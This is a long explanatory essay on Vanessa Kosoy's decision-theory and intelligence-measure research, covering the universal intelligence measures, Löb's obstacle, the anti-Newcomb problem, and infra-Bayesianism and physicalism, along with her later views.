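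In a second version of the measure, the ideal machine has a storage device containing a program that computes a utility function, and the agent reads this program after starting up. The score averages over the possible contents of the storage. This follows Kosoy's earlier suggestion that intelligence might be defined without specifying goals. It also eases the degeneracy problem, because a constant utility function is only one of many that the storage could contain. Kosoy calls the agent a "proto-agent" until it reads the storage, because it doesn't yet know which other copies in the physical universe share its goals.

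UIM 2.0 brings back the ontology problem, because N no longer describes the physical universe and cannot supply terms for the utility function. The function has to give a value to every computable universe. Kosoy illustrates a solution with an agent that wants gliders in the Game of Life. Its utility function uses a chosen rule to translate any sequence of numbers into a history of live and dead cells, then separates the cells that obey the rules of Life from those that break them. It gives the first group the usual utility for gliders and the second group zero or some fixed amount, and adds the two. The agent doesn't have to believe that it lives in the Game of Life, and looks for places in the real universe that work like it.

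Kosoy argued that the choice of translation rule matters little, because a hypothesis written for one rule can include a converter to another, which changes its weight by at most a constant factor. That factor can be large, since a 20-bit converter divides a hypothesis's weight by about a million. In *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* (2015), Kosoy pointed out that an agent whose utility function discounts the future steeply would still care a lot about the distant future, because a late period in one universe is the beginning of another. A commenter objected that the prior leaves out uncomputable universes, and Kosoy replied that only computable things exist at the fundamental level.

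### Löb's theorem and self-trust

A reader of UIM 1.0 had pointed out that it did not explain how an agent can trust its own reasoning, and Kosoy agreed. *Overcoming the Loebian obstacle using evidence logic*, from March 2014, illustrates the problem with Lucy, an AI that acts only on proofs and is considering replacing itself with an improved version, Lucy2. Lucy would like to argue that Lucy2 will act only on proofs that an action is good, so its actions will be good. Löb's theorem prevents this. If a system that includes arithmetic can prove "if s is provable, then s is true", it can already prove s, so Lucy cannot establish in general that its system proves only truths. Kosoy's "evidence logic" extends cousin_it's weighing of proofs by also counting evidence that evidence exists, at reduced strength. Evidence of strength 0.9 that s has a probability of at least 0.9 counts toward s with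 a strength of 0.81. Each statement then gets a range of probabilities. *Logical thermodynamics*, from 28 March, tries to make the probability of A equal that of "A and B" plus that of "A and not B", which evidence logic did not guarantee. It averages over all assignments that satisfy this rule, giving less weight to those that fit the evidence badly, and a "temperature" controls how much uncertainty remains. Kosoy had not yet shown that the averages exist or that the system overcomes Löb's obstacle, so the 2014 measures still did not explain how an agent can trust its own reasoning.

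### A simpler account and a new fault

Many readers struggled with the notation. One, whose work Kosoy had used, put off reading the UIM 2.0 post for days and was still mostly lost even after the summary. Another said a year later that the intelligence metric posts had been incomprehensible, but found the 2015 follow-up clear. Kosoy told the first reader that the next version would introduce no notation until the final formula. *Agents with Cartesian childhood and Physicalist adulthood*, posted on 22 March, fits that description and is almost certainly the promised version. It recaps UIM 2.0 in a paragraph of plain words, but also corrects a fault and changes the measure.

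The measure is flawed because it depends on the reference machine, a problem Kosoy had previously believed the quasi-Solomonoff prior solved. She imagines a prior that strongly favours a universe full of creatures called Snarks, which reward any robot whose code is all zeros and eat every other robot. The all-zero program would get the highest intelligence score, though it does nothing intelligent.

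Kosoy's remedy is to have a "child" machine write the program for a separate "adult" machine. The child receives observations but has no output channels. At a time the human operators choose, the hardware copies the program into the adult, which then acts in the world. The new measure scores the child's program by the program it writes for the adult. It assumes only that the adult's program is the one the child would have written, so no Snark can reward the child for its own code.

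Suppose the prior gives the Snark universe a probability of 0.99 and an ordinary universe 0.01. The all-zero program has a utility of 1 among Snarks and 0 elsewhere, while a useful program has the reverse. Without a childhood, the all-zero program scores 0.99 and the useful one 0.01. With a childhood, the best child is one that learns, because a child that looks for Snarks before deciding what to write scores 1, while one that always writes zeros scores 0.99. Learning helps only if the child can tell the universes apart in time, so a trap that gives no sign until the adult acts, like the one Leike and Hutter later used, would still distort the score. Kosoy wanted a theorem showing that the new measure depends only weakly on the reference machine, but did not have one.

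She also thought a child without output channels would be less dangerous than an adult AI, though the program it wrote might still do harm, for example by making people who read it want to run it. One reader asked to see the calculation for a completely specified device, such as a thermostat or a circuit that adds 32-bit numbers. Kosoy replied that this would be very complicated, because the Solomonoff probabilities are uncomputable and she was not sure anyone had found the right definition of logical probability. She said she would consider a simplified example with a computable set of universes.

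## How an agent identifies itself, and what passed into the learning-theoretic agenda

The 2014 measures score a program by the value of deciding to install it, but they don't specify which parts of the universe the program should treat as its own decisions once it is running. An updateless agent usually settles this by quining, which means referring to its own source code. The agent looks for every place where the universe computes that code and assumes that its choice determines what happens in all of them. Kosoy argues in *Identity and quining in UDT* that source code alone doesn't contain enough information to define an agent.

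### The anti-Newcomb problem

Kosoy's example changes Newcomb's problem so that Omega simulates a UDT agent in the player's place, instead of the player. Omega fills the opaque box if the simulated agent takes only that box. A UDT player can't tell this apart from the usual problem, because the simulation runs the player's own code. It therefore takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A CDT player takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000, since nothing it does affects the simulation.

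Kosoy acknowledged that another LessWrong user had already posed a version of this problem. She was troubled that a UDT agent would rewrite itself into a different kind of agent if it could, which means UDT is not the best choice by its own standard. She did not think the problem supported CDT.

Kosoy's solution is to define the agent by its origin. Someone who builds an AI and installs it in a robot knows where it is, and has no reason to let it mistake itself for something else with the same code. The agent should therefore reason from the position of the precursor that created it. A precursor facing this Omega would see that the opaque box will be full whatever it builds, so it would build an agent that takes both boxes. The reader jessicat summarized the idea as asking what agent a UDT agent would design, then doing what that agent does, and Kosoy agreed this was about right.

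Ordinary UDT chooses a policy f, which assigns an output to every possible input, to maximize

E[ U() | A(j) = f(j) for every input j ]

U is a program that computes the utility of the universe, E is an expected value under logical uncertainty, and A is the agent's own program, which gets into its own definition by quining. Kosoy first replaced A with whatever program the precursor P produces. This fails if the agent has enough computing power to suspect that P produces an agent that follows the same rule. If Omega is simulating that rule, the agent's choice again becomes correlated with the simulation, and under some settings the agent takes one box. Kosoy's next version maximizes

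E[ U() | P() = LUT(f) ]

LUT(f) is a program that stores the policy f as a lookup table. A table does no reasoning, so assuming that P wrote one provides no information about Omega's simulation. When Omega simulates UDT, a table that takes one box gets $1,000,000 and a table that takes both gets $1,001,000, so the agent takes both.

A lookup table for a realistic agent would be astronomically large, so Kosoy also tried replacing tables with programs. The agent spends part of its time choosing a program, ignoring its actual input, and the rest running it. Another rule needs less computation because it considers only the input received. It suits agents that cannot read their own code, as humans apparently cannot, but it fails in problems like counterfactual mugging, where the agent's response to some other input matters. Her last version uses quining again so that instances of the agent with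 different inputs can take each other into account.

### Whether any agent can avoid losing

Kosoy uses "XDT" to mean the correct decision theory, whatever it turns out to be. Omega can simulate an XDT agent as easily as a UDT agent, and Kosoy accepts that an XDT agent would then get only $1,000.

| Player | Omega simulates UDT | Omega simulates XDT |
|---|---|---|
| Program that always takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
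| UDT agent | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| CDT agent | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| XDT agent | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

No player in the table beats XDT at the same game. But when Omega simulates the player's own theory, UDT gets a thousand times as much as XDT. A reader, Manfred, asked why XDT shouldn't take one box and collect the million. Kosoy answered that the precursor knows that XDT takes both boxes and cannot change that, so the opaque box will be empty and an XDT agent does at least as well as any other. Manfred replied that this begs the question, because they were arguing about what the correct theory does.

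Kosoy and Manfred used "correct" in different senses. Kosoy meant the algorithm that a rational precursor should build, given what Omega will do. Manfred meant the best output for an agent that knows Omega is simulating it. One-boxing is unstable under Kosoy's definition because if XDT took one box, the opaque box would be full, and a precursor could earn $1,000 more by building a two-boxer. The metatickle measure of 2013 recommended two-boxing for a similar reason. Kosoy's definition is consistent, but an agent that follows it gives up $999,000 to ensure that no rival does better, and a critic who judges a theory by its winnings has little reason to accept that.

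Manfred and another reader, KnaveOfAllTrades, also argued that Omega can make any chosen algorithm lose. KnaveOfAllTrades imagined a world that destroys every machine running a given algorithm before it can act. Kosoy replied that a decision theory need only do well in "decision-determined" problems, Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for problems where the payoff depends on what an agent decides and not on how it decides. She then built a version of the objection that meets this condition, in which Omega simulates XDT and penalizes the player for making the same choice. If XDT chooses between two options by tossing a coin, every player matches it half the time, so XDT does as well as any other player.

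A reader called V_V pointed out that Omega could penalize a particular distribution of choices. Kosoy answered that an agent that knows which distribution Omega penalizes can produce another. She found a harder case, in which Omega runs copies of the player, runs XDT, and penalizes a close match between the two distributions. XDT can cope if its copies share random bits that Omega cannot see, like a password from the precursor. V_V objected that this defeats the purpose of making Omega a predictor. Kosoy disagreed, because the remaining class of problems still includes Newcomb's. But in her reply she considerably narrowed her claim, saying only that XDT would be optimal for a natural class of problems, and she had not proved that any algorithm is.

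### Copies and powerful successors

Quining lets two programs that recognize each other as copies cooperate safely in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Kosoy's proposal might lose this advantage. Kosoy replied that two XDT agents with symmetric precursors will also cooperate, because an assumption about what one precursor builds also determines what the other builds. But if the other copy exists by coincidence, its behaviour doesn't depend on the precursor's decision, and Kosoy considers cooperation irrational in that case.

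Wei Dai, who originated UDT, saw a connection with an older problem: if most agents in the multiverse follow UDT, they should cooperate with a randomly chosen agent, so humans, who are not UDT agents yet, might do better by building an AI that defects. Kosoy analyzed a version in which mutual cooperation pays 5 and defecting against a cooperator pays 6. The opponents end up cooperating whatever the precursor builds, so under her theories the precursor builds a defector. Dai suggested a more realistic case, in which a human-built AI meets an alien AI in space and each side must decide whether to arm. He concluded that if both sides used Kosoy's theory, peace would depend on how strongly the human designer's reasoning correlates with the alien designer's.

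Dai mainly worried that an agent with more computing power than its precursor could run the precursor's program and see what it outputs. Under Kosoy's formulas, the agent would then have to assume something it knows to be false. Kosoy suggested calculating expected values with only as much computing power as the precursor had, while the agent uses its extra power to search more options. She added that she needed to think more about this.

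When Dai asked what the anti-Newcomb problem was meant to model, Kosoy said she had no specific scenario in mind. Her interest came from the design of a realistic AI, which has continuous streams of input and output and has to take a description of its hardware into account. She thought the natural way to include that description was a precursor that averages over all theories of physics containing the hardware. UIM 2.0 had used much the same construction to score programs.

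### From ideal scores to learning guarantees

Manfred had argued that what was really missing was a good account of logical counterfactuals, meaning what would follow if an algorithm gave an output that it does not give. Kosoy replied that the correct approach would come from complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require. Her 2016 work on optimal polynomial-time estimators develops this idea. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. An estimator is optimal if no other polynomial-time algorithm has a noticeably lower average squared error on random inputs.

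Suppose the answer to a hard mathematical question is "yes" (1) for 70% of inputs and "no" (0) for the rest, and no fast algorithm can find any pattern in the answers. Always estimating 1 gives an average squared error of 0.30, while always estimating 0.7 gives 0.21, the lowest that a fast algorithm can achieve. So 0.7 works as a probability of "yes", even though unlimited computing would determine each answer. This approach resembles the 2013 use of the most accurate predictor that finishes within time T, but it describes what happens as problems get larger, which allows general theorems.

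In 2018 Kosoy set out the learning-theoretic agenda, a programme to base AI alignment on a mathematical theory of learning agents. In the early posts, Kosoy defined an ideal score and asked which program would get the highest one. In learning theory, researchers instead try to prove that some agent will do nearly as well as possible across a class of environments, and to work out how long this will take. They usually measure performance by regret, the gap between an agent's results and those of the best policy for its environment. If one slot machine pays 0.6 per play on average and another pays 0.5, an agent that plays the worse machine 200 times in 10,000 has an expected regret of 20, or 0.002 per play. An agent has learned the environment if its regret per play approaches zero.

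Kosoy later argued that this matters for decision theory because an agent has to get its beliefs from somewhere, so they must be at least the kind of thing it could learn. CDT, EDT and UDT all start from beliefs in a particular form, such as a causal diagram or a program containing copies of the agent. UDT's standard examples describe Omega from the viewpoint of an onlooker who already knows how Omega works.

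Learning theory also had difficulty with agents inside the universe, because a standard Bayesian agent is reliable only if one of its hypotheses is true, and an agent cannot contain a full description of a universe that contains it. In August 2020, Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed infra-Bayesianism as an answer in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a later introduction by Brittany Gelb, traces the framework to the learning-theoretic agenda. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave parts of the world undetermined, and the agent prepares for the worst case among the remaining possibilities. If all it knows about a bet is that the chance of winning $1 is between 0.3 and 0.9, it values the bet at $0.30 and prefers a certain $0.50.

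Kosoy herself links infra-Bayesianism to her earlier interest in updateless decision theory (UDT). She described an early form of the theory as effectively a rigorous version of UDT. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, she said that infra-Bayesianism formally solves a large class of the problems for which people invented UDT.

### Physicalism and the old problems

Infra-Bayesianism by itself separates the agent from its environment. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) removes that separation and presents the resulting theory as an account of naturalized induction. Each hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical state of the universe and the outputs of programs. A mathematical operation, the bridge transform, then determines which computations the universe is running. An agent locates itself by finding the inputs on which the universe runs the agent's source code.

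Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp may depend on the output. Under the hypothesis, the lamp has a 90% chance of being on if the output is 1 and a 20% chance if it is 0. The difference is 0.7, so the bridge transform assigns a probability of at least 0.7 to the universe running the program. If the lamp had the same chance of being on for both outputs, it would provide no evidence that anything was running the program. The transform never rules out a computation, because a closer look at the universe might reveal it.

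Kosoy and Appel answer the ontology problem by attaching value to computations instead of physical states. The agent tries to minimize a "loss" that depends on which computations the universe runs and what they output. An agent that wants gliders in the Game of Life, Kosoy's example from 2014, cares whether the universe runs the computations that make up a game with gliders. Its values then stay the same whether quantum mechanics or classical physics is used to describe the universe. In 2015 Kosoy still approached this problem by converting between descriptions. *The Role of Physics in UDT* (Squark, 2015) sums over programs that take little compute and translate one encoding of the universe into another. It leaves the connection between physics and the agent's experience to a later post.

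The new approach has an awkward consequence called the monotonicity principle, under which running more computations can never make things worse. A selfish agent must therefore regard death as the worst outcome, and no world can be worse than nothing at all, though people plainly can imagine such worlds. In a review a year later, Kosoy called this the strongest objection to the theory and said that every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) examines a version of the theory without this restriction.

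Kosoy and Appel also change how UDT handles copies. They call its usual rule unfair because it makes an agent responsible for copies with fake memories, and an agent that cannot trust its memory cannot learn. A physicalist agent takes responsibility for its response to a history only if the universe actually ran the agent through that history. Kosoy had also complained in 2015 that UDT agents claim too many copies as themselves, but the remedy then was to define the agent by its precursor. Physicalism goes back to defining the agent by its source code and restricts which runs of the code count.

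### Physicalist intelligence

The definition closest to the Squark posts is that of "physicalist intelligence", which *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* gives as

g(G | ξ; ζ, L) = −log Pr_{π∼ξ}[ L_pol(⌜G⌝, π, ζ) ≤ L_pol(⌜G⌝, G\*, ζ) ]

G is the agent's program, ⌜G⌝ is its source code and G\* is the policy it carries out. L is the loss function, ζ is the prior over hypotheses, and L_pol is the expected loss of a policy. The formula uses the probability that a policy π, drawn at random from a baseline distribution ξ, does at least as well as G. The lower this probability is, the more intelligent G is.

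Suppose there are four policies whose expected losses don't depend on which agent's code is involved. The scores below use base-2 logarithms.

| Policy | Probability under ξ | Expected loss | Chance that a random policy does at least as well | Intelligence of an agent with this policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 bits |
| B | 1/4 | 0.6 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| C | 1/8 | 0.4 | 1/4 | 2 bits |
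| D | 1/8 | 0.1 | 1/8 | 3 bits |

The earlier measures scored an agent by its expected utility, whereas this one scores it by how hard it is to match by chance. This fixes the degenerate case Kosoy raised in 2013, where the loss is the same whatever happens. A random policy then always does at least as well as the agent, so every agent scores 0 instead of the maximum. The Snarks of 2014 also have much less influence. The formula compares policies while keeping the code fixed, so creatures that reward a program purely for its code help every policy equally. A universe that punishes one particular action would still distort the ranking if the prior gave it enough weight. Kosoy and Appel suggest simplicity priors for both ζ and ξ, which leaves the choice of reference machine open.

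They found no obvious physicalist counterpart of AIXI, because no agent can have infinite g. They expected an extended version of the theory to allow a proof that agents with arbitrarily high finite g exist, since an agent could read its own code by quining and search for a nearly optimal policy by brute force. They had not yet proved regret bounds. On this point physicalism is closer to the Squark posts than to the rest of the agenda, since it defines an ideal without showing that a practical agent can learn to approach it.

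### Kosoy's later views

Kosoy returned to the anti-Newcomb problem in a comment on quining in physicalism. A program can refer to itself in more than one way, so the theory can recommend more than one action. The UDT agent that loses to CDT corresponds to one form of self-reference, and Kosoy suggested that another form might do as well as CDT. She did not prove this or explain how an agent would settle on the better form.

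In the same comment, Kosoy revises her view of agents that don't know their own code, a problem she had raised in 2015. A person using the theory as advice can follow a procedure that has access to its own code, even if it has no access to the code of the brain carrying it out. When someone uses the theory to measure intelligence, they need to know the agent's code, but the agent doesn't. This removes one of her original reasons for wanting a decision theory without quining.

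Her published work has moved toward learning theory. In the year after the physicalism post, she worked mostly on regret bounds for infra-Bayesian bandits, which generalize the slot-machine problem, and made little progress on physicalism's open questions. Kosoy is now a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel, and according to her LessWrong profile, *Vanessa Kosoy*, her doctoral research and her alignment research are the same. The profile lists two papers from 2025, *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory* and *Ambiguous Online Learning*. The second appears in the *Conference Program* of the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory.

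UDT remains an open question for the agenda. Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes an Omega that returns every week to ask for $100 because of the same coin toss, and a UDT agent pays every time, forever. Demski also imagines a prior that gives a 50% chance to a world of lizards who reward agents for not being updateless. A UDT agent with this prior may keep obeying the lizards long after learning that it lives on Earth.

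A reply to Demski dated 12 December 2025 links to *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* and is almost certainly Kosoy's. It accepts that an agent cannot be perfectly updateless and also learn, and argues that an agent should keep to its prior about physics but learn from experience about logic. Kosoy's reasoning elsewhere helps explain why the two are treated differently. Physical experiments can cause irreversible harm, whereas an agent with ample computing power can test mathematical hypotheses safely, provided the computations have no side effects. The reply expresses this as a no-regret condition for "Formal Computational Realism", which seems to be a newer name for infra-Bayesian physicalism. Kosoy believes the condition implies something like Demski's requirement that an agent eventually accept what it has learned, but has not yet proved it.
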